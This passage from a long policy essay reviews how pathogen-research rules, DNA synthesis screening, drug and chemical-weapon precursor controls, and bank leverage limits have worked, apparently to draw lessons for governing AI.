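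Lipsitch is less sure, even though he wanted stricter rules. He told reporters that agencies could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

The two sides also disagree widely about the risk itself. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, multiplied the rate of past laboratory infections by the chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak. They estimated that each year of such work on dangerous flu strains in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier replied that his laboratory had far better protection than the ones behind those figures, and he estimated less than one such accident in billions of years. A reviewer would reject almost any flu experiment of this kind based on Lipsitch's figure, but could approve nearly all of them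 based on Fouchier's. Records can't settle the matter because accidents in the best-protected laboratories are too rare, and a few decades without one would be consistent with both estimates.

### Screening the supplier

Governments can also control a material that researchers buy. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies that build it from a sequence the customer sends. In gene-synthesis screening, the company compares each order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is before deciding whether to fill the order. The company doesn't have to predict the result of an experiment, and it can apply the same check to universities, private firms and foreign buyers.

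Screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders began voluntarily. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), scientists announced in 2002 that they had made poliovirus from synthetic material, and companies began developing screening software in the mid-2000s. The US government first issued advice and later attached conditions to research funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) required researchers with federal life-science grants to buy from suppliers that screened.

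The framework initially required suppliers to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. On 13 October 2026 the standard was due to tighten, with checks on stretches as short as 50. Suppliers would also have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days before the change, the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

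President Trump's order of May 2025 also called for a revised or new framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, US senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the science office that it was still unclear whether one existed. The government has since issued a new national policy, but it will take effect slowly. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH's requirement to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers starts on 13 July 2027, and its requirements for the benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own start on 11 October 2027. The older requirements apply until then.

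Like the research rules, the new policy covers only federally funded science, and only Congress can extend it to everyone else, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A private buyer in the United States can still lawfully order from a company that does not screen orders. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers and would test suppliers with fake dangerous orders. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (GEN, 2026). The AI executives' support fits the worry that AI will make dangerous sequences easier to design, since a design must still be made into physical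 DNA or RNA before it can hurt anyone.

Nobody has a firm figure for how many suppliers screen. An industry group whose members promise to screen has claimed to represent about 80% of the world's production capacity, but many small companies don't belong to it, and a malicious customer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Its staff also want 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

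About 34% of DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so an American law would not cover much of the market unless those companies sold to American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that access to the American market could persuade many foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty. That incentive is weakest for companies that sell mainly in their own countries. Screening also doesn't cover pathogens that a laboratory already stores or collects from animals, and much of the disputed research starts with these.

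## How long do controls on precursor chemicals keep their effect?

Chemical companies were screening for suspicious orders long before DNA suppliers were. A precursor is a chemical that someone can turn into a drug, an explosive or a chemical weapon, and governments restrict hundreds of them. Researchers can track the results of drug controls month by month, because hospitals, police forces and drug laboratories routinely record admissions, arrests and purity. Nuclear explosions and pandemics are too rare for researchers to track nuclear and pathogen controls in the same way.

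### Two suppliers in 1995

In the 1990s American producers usually made methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of common medicines. Making either one takes a large industrial plant, so few companies do it. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports The Oregonian's argument that this reliance on a few companies makes methamphetamine unusually vulnerable to government pressure, since cannabis and cocaine come from plants that farmers can grow.

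In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that provided more than half of the precursors for the country's illegal methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) compared the market before and after the shutdown, relying heavily on California records.

| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
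| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Property and violent crime | No substantial fall | None needed |

Methamphetamine use among people who were arrested also fell by 55%. Crime, including burglary, hardly changed after the shutdown, even though methamphetamine users commit a lot of it.

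If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the shutdown prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is a large benefit from closing two companies, but much less than a permanent halving would have achieved.

It is harder to say how much of the fall came from the shutdown, because a federal rule on ephedrine tablets took effect that August. By the end of 1995, the DEA and foreign officials had also blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine on its way to drug cartels. James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu compared hospital admissions in three western states and attributed the fall to the rule. They found similar drops after rules that took effect in 1989 and 1997, and all three effects almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months.

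Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, checked those findings against other records. It seems doubtful that precursor controls caused the 1989 drop, because emergency visits involving cocaine, heroin and marijuana fell at about the same time, during a wider crackdown on drugs. The evidence for an effect in 1995 is stronger. Visits for other drugs rose slightly, and the share of men arrested in San Diego who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. But the price series Reuter and Caulkins used shows no increase in 1995, whereas Dobkin and Nicosia found that the price tripled. Quarterly averages can blur a brief spike, but a tripling should still show up to some extent. The fall in use is therefore better established than the rise in price.

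### The cold-medicine loophole

Each time the United States restricted methamphetamine precursors, it left some products unregulated, and producers switched to those. A 1988 law regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in tablets (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*). Congress restricted ephedrine tablets in 1993 and tightened the rules on other medicines in 1996, but exempted blister packs. In 2000 it lowered the permitted quantities but kept the exemption. Many small laboratories ended up using cold medicine from ordinary shops.

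Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which is used to make methamphetamine, and made shops keep them behind the counter or locked up. Most also required buyers to show identification. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues compared those that already had a law with those that didn't yet, while allowing for each state's existing trend. The laws cut the number of laboratories that police discovered by 36%, and their production capacity by about 26%. Prices did not rise, and neither workplace nor hospital drug tests showed a fall in use.

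The tests could have missed people who merely used less, because methamphetamine stays detectable in urine for three to five days and halving the dose shortens that by only 9 to 12 hours. But the lack of any price increase also suggests that supply held up, probably because Mexican producers replaced the lost production. Mississippi later went further and required a prescription, and Scott Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker also found fewer small laboratories there and no evidence of a change in price.

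These laws still did some good by reducing the number of home laboratories, which catch fire and leave toxic waste. Preventing those harms is a different goal from reducing drug use, and it is debatable whether it justified the inconvenience to people with colds.

### Mexico changes the recipe

Mexico began limiting pseudoephedrine imports in 2005, in 2007 closed a company that had illegally imported more than 60 tons of it, and in 2008 banned imports of both pseudoephedrine and ephedrine. James Cunningham and colleagues estimated that voluntary admissions for methamphetamine treatment in Mexico fell by 12% after the import limits and by 56% after the company closed (Medical Xpress, *Drug control efforts in Mexico reduce methamphetamine treatment admissions*, 2010). Treatment admissions are an imperfect measure of drug use, because a shortage can push some users into treatment even as others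 stop using.

The shortage spread to the United States, where, according to the US Department of Justice, methamphetamine prices peaked in 2007 and then fell during 2008 and 2009 while purity rose. Mexican producers had switched to a method based on another chemical, phenyl-2-propanone (P2P).

At first this made the drug weaker. Methamphetamine has two mirror-image forms, one much more potent than the other. The old precursors yield the potent form, while P2P tends to give a mixture. In *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, James Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues (2013) found that unequal mixtures of the two forms rose from about 4% of the methamphetamine samples in a DEA database before Mexico's controls to about 37% in 2010. Samples of heroin, cocaine and marijuana showed no comparable change. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that a sizeable part of the American supply had become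 less harmful, which would be a success even though the quantity supplied rebounded.

The longer-term evidence is less encouraging. DEA figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* show that the price of a pure gram fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while purity rose from 56% to 92%. Purity figures don't distinguish between the more and less potent forms of the drug, so some of the loss of potency may have lasted. But *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* describes the P2P method as better suited to large-scale production. The controls may therefore have pushed producers towards a method that let them make more of the drug, though nobody knows whether they would have adopted it anyway.

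Producers can also switch back to earlier precursors. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reports that methamphetamine traffickers relied increasingly on P2P and related chemicals from 2014 to 2021. After some of these chemicals came under international control, traffickers in some countries returned to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. These two made up about two-thirds of the methamphetamine precursors that authorities seized in 2024.

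### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that a small parcel can supply many users. In May 2019, China banned fentanyl and its chemical relatives as a group, which removed the incentive to invent slightly different versions. Chinese suppliers turned to selling precursors, mainly to Mexican criminal groups that made the drug themselves. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* describes how suppliers offered alternatives when international rules covered the two main precursors.

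This looked like another failed control until deaths began to fall after 2023. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues (2026) report that American deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023 and that the annual rate had dropped by more than a third by the end of 2024. They suggest that a major disruption of supply, possibly caused by Chinese government action, was a large part of the reason for the decline. Reuter and Caulkins, who had been cautious about the methamphetamine results, both worked on the study.

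The evidence is indirect. Mentions of fentanyl shortages on Reddit jumped in mid-2023, and deaths in Canada fell at around the same time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Canada also depends on Chinese precursors but has quite different drug policies, so American policing or treatment can't easily explain the declines in both countries.

The Canadian comparison doesn't rule out every rival explanation. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* notes one, that many of the people at highest risk had already died, which could have happened in both countries. Demand may also have fallen. The timing weakens the case for crediting diplomacy, because the formal agreement between Washington and Beijing came in November 2023, months after the decline began. China may have acted earlier, but the public record is inconclusive.

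If precursor controls did cause the shortage, it has lasted longer than we would expect from the methamphetamine record. Caulkins himself finds this odd. "Why the heck haven't they been able to figure out another source?" he asked about the traffickers in an Inter-American Dialogue article (2026).

### A list and a purpose

Governments that want to ban chemical weapons face the same problem of substitution, and they also have to leave a huge lawful industry alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, therefore combines lists of specific chemicals with a much broader ban.

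The lists are called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total for research, medicine and protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. One example is thiodiglycol, an ingredient in some inks and a precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War chemical weapon that factories now use to make plastics.

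Governments collect reports from companies that handle scheduled chemicals above certain quantities and pass the reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that verification extends to plants that make "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals", a broad class of carbon compounds outside the schedules. A plant that makes a harmless compound may later be able to make a dangerous one.

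Under the broader ban, known as the general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The schedules only list chemicals for inspectors to check. According to the annex that contains them, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

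Suppose a government holds 50 tonnes of a toxic compound that appears in no schedule and says it is for medical research. If medical research could use only a few kilograms, the quantity alone puts the government in breach, even though the compound is unscheduled.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons by August 2025, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and the OPCW confirmed in 2023 that they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But most of those weapons belonged to governments that had decided to give them up.

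### What the Australia Group adds

The Convention provides for factory inspections, but a country that wants chemical weapons may first have to buy chemicals and equipment abroad. Iraq bought both abroad during its war with Iran in the 1980s, when it used mustard gas and nerve agents. In response, Australia, 14 other countries and the European Commission formed the Australia Group in 1985 to coordinate their export controls. By June 2026, its members were 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group, 2026).

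Australia Group members require export licences for more than 60 precursors, including some that are not in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. They also control equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors, pumps and valves. A producer who switches to different precursors may still need a corrosion-resistant reactor. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) also says governments should not let exporters evade the controls by putting a controlled part inside an uncontrolled product.

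Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group leaves licensing decisions to its members. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, calls the group's lists de facto international standards but describes renewed criticism of it. Some governments outside the group have long complained that it restricts chemical trade that the Chemical Weapons Convention was supposed to protect.

### Chlorine, Syria and Novichok

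Chlorine was among the first chemical weapons of the First World War, but it is not on any schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's rules on organic chemicals don't cover it either, because it is an element, not a carbon compound. Water companies use it to disinfect drinking water, and manufacturers use it in many products. Licensing every sale would disrupt the water supply of whole countries.

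Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped both chlorine and sarin after that. The chlorine attacks needed no restricted chemical. The sarin attacks suggested that Syria's declaration had been incomplete, a problem that can also undermine nuclear accounting.

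The general purpose criterion did not prevent those bombings, but it meant that Syria could not claim its chlorine was lawful. In 2021 the OPCW's members voted to suspend some of Syria's rights under the Convention. Export controls had also failed to stop earlier sales to Syria. In 2014 Britain's foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that British companies had sold the country chemicals in the 1980s that Syria had probably used to make nerve agents.

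The Soviet Union also got around the lists by developing Novichok, a family of nerve agents that the schedules did not cover. In 2018 attackers used one of them against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. The agent was still unscheduled, but under the general purpose criterion it was a chemical weapon from the moment somebody made it to harm people. The Convention's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the following year, decades after Soviet chemists had invented them.

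### How much time a control buys

The largest effects came when a government suddenly removed a supplier that much of the trade relied on. Treatment admissions fell far more after the closure of one Mexican company than after the import limits two years earlier, and the American restrictions on thousands of shops had no visible effect on use. Producers have time to find alternatives when a rule is announced months ahead or covers only a small part of the supply.

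In the methamphetamine cases with the best data, the effects of controls lasted from a few months to about two years. Congress passed its precursor laws of 1988, 1993, 1996 and 2000 three to five years apart. Even if each law had worked for the full two years, producers would have spent much of the period adapted to the latest one. Governments can disrupt supply again, but they first have to find a new bottleneck, and fewer may remain each time. Reuter and Caulkins point out that the burden on lawful users may persist as the benefit fades.

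Drug markets are probably a harsh test for such controls. Sales to millions of customers give producers a reason to find a way around the controls, many producers try at once, and a successful recipe spreads. A small group that wants to make a nerve agent has no such market, so losing one ingredient could delay it for longer. A long delay is less likely for a government with its own chemists and plenty of money.

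Lists remain useful because a customs officer can check a shipment against one without knowing what the buyer intends. But buyers can also use a list to see which chemicals to avoid. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (2026) describes the result for recreational drugs as "whack-a-mole", with producers replacing each substance as soon as a government bans it. Banning a whole chemical family, as China did with fentanyl, makes the next substitute harder to find but doesn't cover chemicals outside the family. Under a purpose-based rule, an unlisted substitute is illegal on the day somebody makes it for a banned use. Enforcing that rule takes evidence of intent, which usually arrives late, and until then enforcement in practice relies mostly on the list.

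## What do leverage limits show about controlling an amplifier?

Borrowing is too useful for governments to ban, so financial regulators limit how much banks, investors and home buyers may borrow. These limits are the best-documented control on an amplifier, because banks have published accounts for well over a century and economists can compare many countries and crises.

### How a small loss becomes a large sale

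A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 5 has borrowed the other 95, mostly from depositors, so its leverage is 20. If borrowers then default on loans worth 3, the bank's assets fall to 97 but it still owes 95, so its capital falls to 2 and its leverage rises to nearly 49. Capital of 2 supports assets of only 40 at the old leverage, so the bank has to sell assets worth 57 and use the money to repay debt.

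A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 10 starts with a leverage of 10. After the same loss it has capital of 7, which supports assets of 70, so it sells 27. The general formula is:

Forced sale = loss × (leverage − 1)

This assumes the bank returns to its original leverage without raising new capital. The more indebted bank could avoid the sale by raising 2.85 from investors, but few people want to buy shares in a bank that has just lost most of its capital.

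The sale also spreads the loss. Bad loans are hard to sell quickly, so the bank will probably sell bonds. If selling 57 of bonds lowers their price by 1%, another bank with 100 of the same bonds and capital of 5 loses 1 and has to sell 19, even though it never made a bad loan. Its sales push the price down further. With capital of 10, it would have to sell only 9. Banks have little reason to consider the losses they impose on each other, which is one of the main arguments for a legal limit.

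### The main limits

Regulators usually express leverage as capital divided by assets, so a bank with assets worth 20 times its capital has a leverage ratio of 5%. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, sets the international standards, and each country writes them into its own law.

The Basel Committee's main rules weight each asset by its risk. Suppose the weights are 0% for government bonds, 50% for mortgages and 100% for business loans. A bank with 40 of bonds, 40 of mortgages and 20 of business loans has risk-weighted assets of 0 + 20 + 20 = 40. If its capital is 4, its risk-weighted capital ratio is 10%. But its capital is 4% of its total assets, so its leverage is 25.

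Risk weights make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, but the weights are forecasts. Before the 2008 crisis, American rules gave a weight of 20% to top-rated mortgage securities, many of which then lost much of their value. Basel III, the reforms that followed, therefore added a leverage ratio that ignores risk weights. A bank's capital must be at least 3% of its total exposure, which includes some commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet. Regulators call this ratio a backstop because they expect it to matter mainly when the risk weights are wrong.

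The largest banks must also hold extra capital, called a surcharge, because their failure would hurt so many others. The United States calculates the surcharge in two ways, one close to the international method and one that counts short-term funding, which lenders can withdraw quickly. Each bank must meet the higher result. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reported in December 2026 that six American banks faced surcharges above the international level.

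Other limits apply to the borrower. Since 1974 the Federal Reserve has required Americans who buy shares with a broker's loan to pay at least half the price themselves, known as a margin requirement. Loan-to-value caps limit a mortgage to a share of the home's value, so a cap of 80% allows the buyer a leverage of 5. *Digging Deeper* (Alam, Alter and colleagues, 2019) reports a median cap of about 75% among 36 economies with such caps at the end of 2016.

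American regulators loosened several of the bank leverage limits in 2026. *Regulatory Capital Rule* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2025) changed the standards for the largest banks from April, capping the leverage requirement for their deposit-taking subsidiaries at 4% (Federal Reserve, 2025). In July the agencies also relaxed a simpler rule that small banks can choose instead of calculating risk weights (Federal Reserve, *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio*, 2026).

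| Limit | Before 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International leverage ratio | 3% | 3% |
| Largest US banking groups | 5% | 3% plus half the surcharge under the international method |
| Their deposit-taking subsidiaries | 6% | The same formula, up to a maximum of 4% |
| Small US banks that choose the simple rule | 9% | 8% |
| US buyers of shares on credit | 50% of the price | 50% of the price |

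The agencies proposed further changes in March 2026. Together with the new leverage rule and planned changes to stress tests, these would cut the core capital that the largest banks need by about 4.8%, or $42.1 billion, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* reports estimated cuts of 5.2% for regional banks and 7.8% for community banks. On 1 December the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said she expected to finish the rules shortly (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026)).

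### Does borrowing cause crises?

In *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (2012), Schularick and Taylor collected annual figures on bank lending in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2008 and tested whether lending growth over the previous five years predicted a financial crisis. The average chance of a crisis in any year was just under 4%. That chance rose by 2.8 percentage points when loan growth was one standard deviation higher, or about 7 percentage points a year.

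Their model rated a randomly chosen crisis year as riskier than a randomly chosen normal year about 72% of the time on the full data, and 65% of the time when forecasting the years after 1983 using only earlier data. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. A regulator could use such a model as a warning signal, but it would miss some crises and raise many false alarms.

Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, in *Financial Crises, Credit Booms, and External Imbalances*, call credit growth the single best predictor of financial instability. But credit growth may not cause the instability. Optimism about house prices, for example, could both increase borrowing and make a crash more likely. Rapid lending also doesn't necessarily raise leverage, since a bank can increase its capital at the same rate as its lending.

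The same three economists and Björn Richter later studied bank balance sheets from 17 countries since 1870 in *Bank Capital Redux*. They found no link between higher capital and a lower risk of a banking crisis, but economies with better-capitalised banks recovered faster. We would expect this if leverage mostly amplifies crises that have other causes. The potential benefit is large, since Schularick and Taylor found that output fell a cumulative 7.9% relative to trend after postwar crises.

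Alam and colleagues studied whether legal caps on loan-to-value ratios reduce borrowing, using a database they built of financial rules in 134 countries between 1990 and 2016. Governments tend to tighten these caps when borrowing is already booming, which can make the caps look ineffective. To correct for this, the researchers gave less weight to cases in which economic conditions made a tightening likely.

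Researchers found that lowering a leverage cap by one percentage point reduced household credit growth by about 0.7 points over the next year when the total change was less than 10 points. For changes of 10 to 25 points, the effect per point was only 0.4. A 5-point change would therefore cut credit growth by about 3.5 points, and a 20-point change would cut it by about 8, rather than the 14 expected at the higher rate. One possible reason is that borrowers facing a severe cap turn to foreign lenders or to companies that the cap doesn't cover. When caps were already tight, tightening them further had less effect on credit and reduced household spending more.

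The evidence on margin requirements is weaker. The Federal Reserve changed its requirement many times between 1934 and 1974, which allowed economists to study the effects. In 1990 Gikas Hardouvelis reported that share prices were less volatile when requirements were higher, but David Hsieh and Merton Miller disputed his statistics the same year. No study has shown directly that a loan-to-value cap or a margin requirement prevented a particular crisis. The case for these limits combines evidence that some of them reduce borrowing with separate evidence that borrowing makes crises worse.

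### Do banks respond by taking more risk?

A leverage ratio treats all assets alike, so a bank at its limit can replace government bonds with risky loans without needing more capital. The loans earn more, so the bank has a reason to do it.

In *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang tested whether a leverage limit leads banks to take more risk. They compared European banks that fell short of the planned Basel ratio with banks that already met it. The banks that fell short took more risk, but their additional capital more than made up for it, so they became less likely to get into serious trouble. Dong Beom Choi, Michael Holcomb and Donald Morgan found a similar pattern in the United States, where banks under the stricter leverage rule moved into higher-yielding securities without a clear rise in their overall risk. The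 push toward riskier assets therefore seems to be real but smaller than the benefit, at least at the limits regulators have tried.

The American agencies gave this side effect as the main reason for their 2025 rule. They were particularly worried about the market for Treasuries, the US government's debt, because large banks act as middlemen there and earn little from it. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, many investors wanted to sell Treasuries and dealers were reluctant to buy them. The Federal Reserve then let banks leave Treasuries out of the leverage calculation for a year.

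Stephen Miran, then a Federal Reserve governor, wanted to consider making that exclusion permanent and argued that the leverage ratio should not be what restricts a bank in ordinary times (Miran 2025, *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*). Other supporters told the agencies that Treasury debt and reserves, the deposits banks keep at the Federal Reserve, had grown over the past decade, so the limit restricted banks more often. One said the agencies had underestimated this growth when they set the limit and had not meant it to restrict banks regularly.

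His fellow governor Michael Barr voted against the rule. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Barr (2025) pointed out that the rule reduced required capital by $219 billion, or 28%, at the banks' deposit-taking subsidiaries. At the parent companies, where other rules still applied, the reduction was only $13 billion, or 1.4%. But banks trade Treasuries mostly through separate brokerage subsidiaries, not the ones that got most of the relief. He expected the banks to pay the freed capital to shareholders or move into more profitable activities. He also accused them of reducing their measured risk to lower their capital requirements, which a leverage ratio is supposed to prevent.

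One critic of the proposal suggested raising the risk-weighted requirements instead, so that the leverage ratio would restrict banks less often. This would deal with the incentive to take risk, but banks would have to hold more capital, which the agencies did not want.

### The rule change of 2004

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms, let the largest investment banks calculate their required capital with their own risk models. By the end of 2007, the five biggest independent investment banks held assets worth roughly 26 to 33 times their capital. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed the following year.

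Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, blamed the 2004 change. Newspapers and several economists repeated a version of his argument in which the SEC abolished a 12-to-1 leverage limit and the banks then borrowed far more. The SEC had estimated that the new method would reduce the deductions used to calculate capital by about 40%.

Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC's trading and markets division during the crisis, replied that the change had not removed such a limit. The large firms had long used a different test, based on what their customers owed them. The old rule applied to their brokerage subsidiaries, not to the parent companies whose leverage later caused alarm. Some of these parent companies had been at least as leveraged in 1998 as in 2006.

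Sirri's account fits the history better, so the 2004 change is poor evidence that removing a cap caused the crisis. But the SEC can still be criticized for setting no firm leverage limit for the parent companies, which had accepted its supervision in return for using the new method. Its inspector general later found that staff knew Bear Stearns' leverage was high and did not make the firm reduce it.

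### Borrowing outside the banks

A limit on banks also gives people a reason to borrow through a non-bank. Archegos, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, did this with contracts called total return swaps. A bank bought shares and passed the gains and losses on to Archegos, which put up a deposit. Archegos never owned the shares, so the 50% margin rule did not apply and other investors couldn't see how much it had at stake. It also escaped most of the rules for investment funds because it managed one family's money.

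According to American prosecutors, Archegos had about $36 billion of its own money in March 2021 and positions worth $160 billion, a leverage ratio of about 4.4. That was more than twice what the margin rule would have allowed. Credit Suisse had at one point accepted deposits averaging 7.5% on its swaps. When some of the shares fell late that month, Archegos could not pay what it owed, and the banks rushed to sell. The banks lost more than $10 billion, about $5.5 billion of it at Credit Suisse. None of them failed at the time, so their own capital did contain the damage.

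British pension funds got into trouble after borrowing against government bonds, called gilts, which are among the safest assets available. They had borrowed so that their investments would rise and fall with the value of the pensions they owed decades into the future. On 23 September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and gilt prices dropped. Lenders demanded more collateral, so the funds sold gilts to raise cash, which lowered prices further.

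The Bank of England bought about £19 billion of gilts over two and a half weeks from 28 September. Its researchers later estimated that forced selling had caused at least half of the fall in prices. Many of the specialised funds that had borrowed were based in Ireland and Luxembourg, where regulators in 2024 required them to hold enough spare assets to survive a rise of three percentage points in gilt yields.

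In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, Bowman (2026) argues that strict bank rules are part of the problem because they push lending towards companies with lighter regulation. She says American mortgage business has been moving that way for 15 years. Looser bank rules might bring some of it back to banks. The alternative is to extend the limits beyond banks, as Ireland and Luxembourg did, but regulators then have to keep up with new ways of borrowing. A rule for banks doesn't cover a family investment firm, and a rule for share loans applies to every investor but doesn't cover swaps.

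### Limits at the wrong time

A fixed leverage limit can make a downturn worse, because it forces banks to sell assets or stop lending when other banks are doing the same. The bank that sold 57 of assets did so to get back to its old ratio. Regulators have tried to reduce this effect with buffers of extra capital above the minimum. A bank that dips into its buffer can keep operating but has to restrict dividends and bonuses. Banks are reluctant to use their buffers because investors may see this as a sign of trouble.

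Basel III also includes a countercyclical buffer, which regulators can raise during a boom and release in a slump. The Bank of England cut Britain's from 1% to zero in March 2020. The United States had left its buffer at zero during the long expansion before the pandemic, so it had nothing to release and suspended part of the leverage rule instead. Barr expects the 2025 loosening to cause the same problem, since banks that use up their spare capital in normal times won't have it in a crisis.

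Good times also weaken the political case for limits. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which American banks automatically face the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had grown to about $210 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review blamed the bank's managers first but also found that weaker rules and supervision had contributed.

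Bowman defends the latest changes as a correction. She says the surcharges rose as the economy grew, even when a bank's share of it stayed roughly the same, and that the Federal Reserve had promised to adjust for this but never did. She adds that requirements would remain above those of 2019. Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, warns in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025) that a series of individually reasonable changes can add up to a large loss of capital. These arguments are compatible, since some limits may have tightened by accident while the changes together still go too far. Judging whether they do requires an estimate of their combined effect, which Cook wanted before the vote.

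### What other controls could borrow

A leverage limit is useful even when nobody knows what will go wrong. Bad mortgages caused the losses of 2008 and rising interest rates caused those of 2023, but the same capital can absorb either kind of loss. A chemical list, by contrast, gives no protection against a substance that nobody thought to include. A limit on another amplifier could have the same advantage if the amplifier makes many dangers worse and regulators cannot predict which will come first.

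Leverage limits also cap borrowing instead of banning it, so banks can keep lending while regulators adjust the cap. Regulators still have to choose a level, and the right one is disputed. In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue that banks should fund 20 to 30% of their assets with capital. They say more capital looks expensive to banks mainly because debt brings tax breaks and government guarantees, which taxpayers pay for. Bowman replies that excessive requirements reduce lending, growth and jobs. Even after decades of data, the levels the two sides recommend differ severalfold, so a regulator of a newer amplifier should expect to start with a rough guess.

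Regulators can enforce a percentage limit only if they can trust the figures behind it. Banks already produce audited accounts for their shareholders, which makes the regulators' job much easier. Anthropic's estimate of how much AI research Claude leads has no comparable outside audit or agreed unit.

Firms can manipulate even audited figures. Lehman Brothers used Repo 105 transactions to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter in 2008, then took it back days later. Bowman's surcharge proposal would make such temporary adjustments less useful by requiring banks to report averages for some measures instead of year-end figures.

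Silicon Valley Bank needed no trick to make its leverage ratio look healthy at the end of 2022. It had unrealised losses of about $15 billion, nearly as much as its entire capital, on bonds that it said it would hold until they matured. The bank disclosed these losses in its published accounts, but the rules did not deduct them from its regulatory capital. The March 2026 proposals would make more large banks count some unrealised losses, though not those on bonds they plan to hold to maturity.

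## Under what conditions have such controls worked?

How successful a control looks depends on what we expect of it. A leverage limit can be worthwhile even if it never prevents a market crash. Export controls did not stop Pakistan from building a bomb, but they helped to expose Libya's attempt.

### What counts as success

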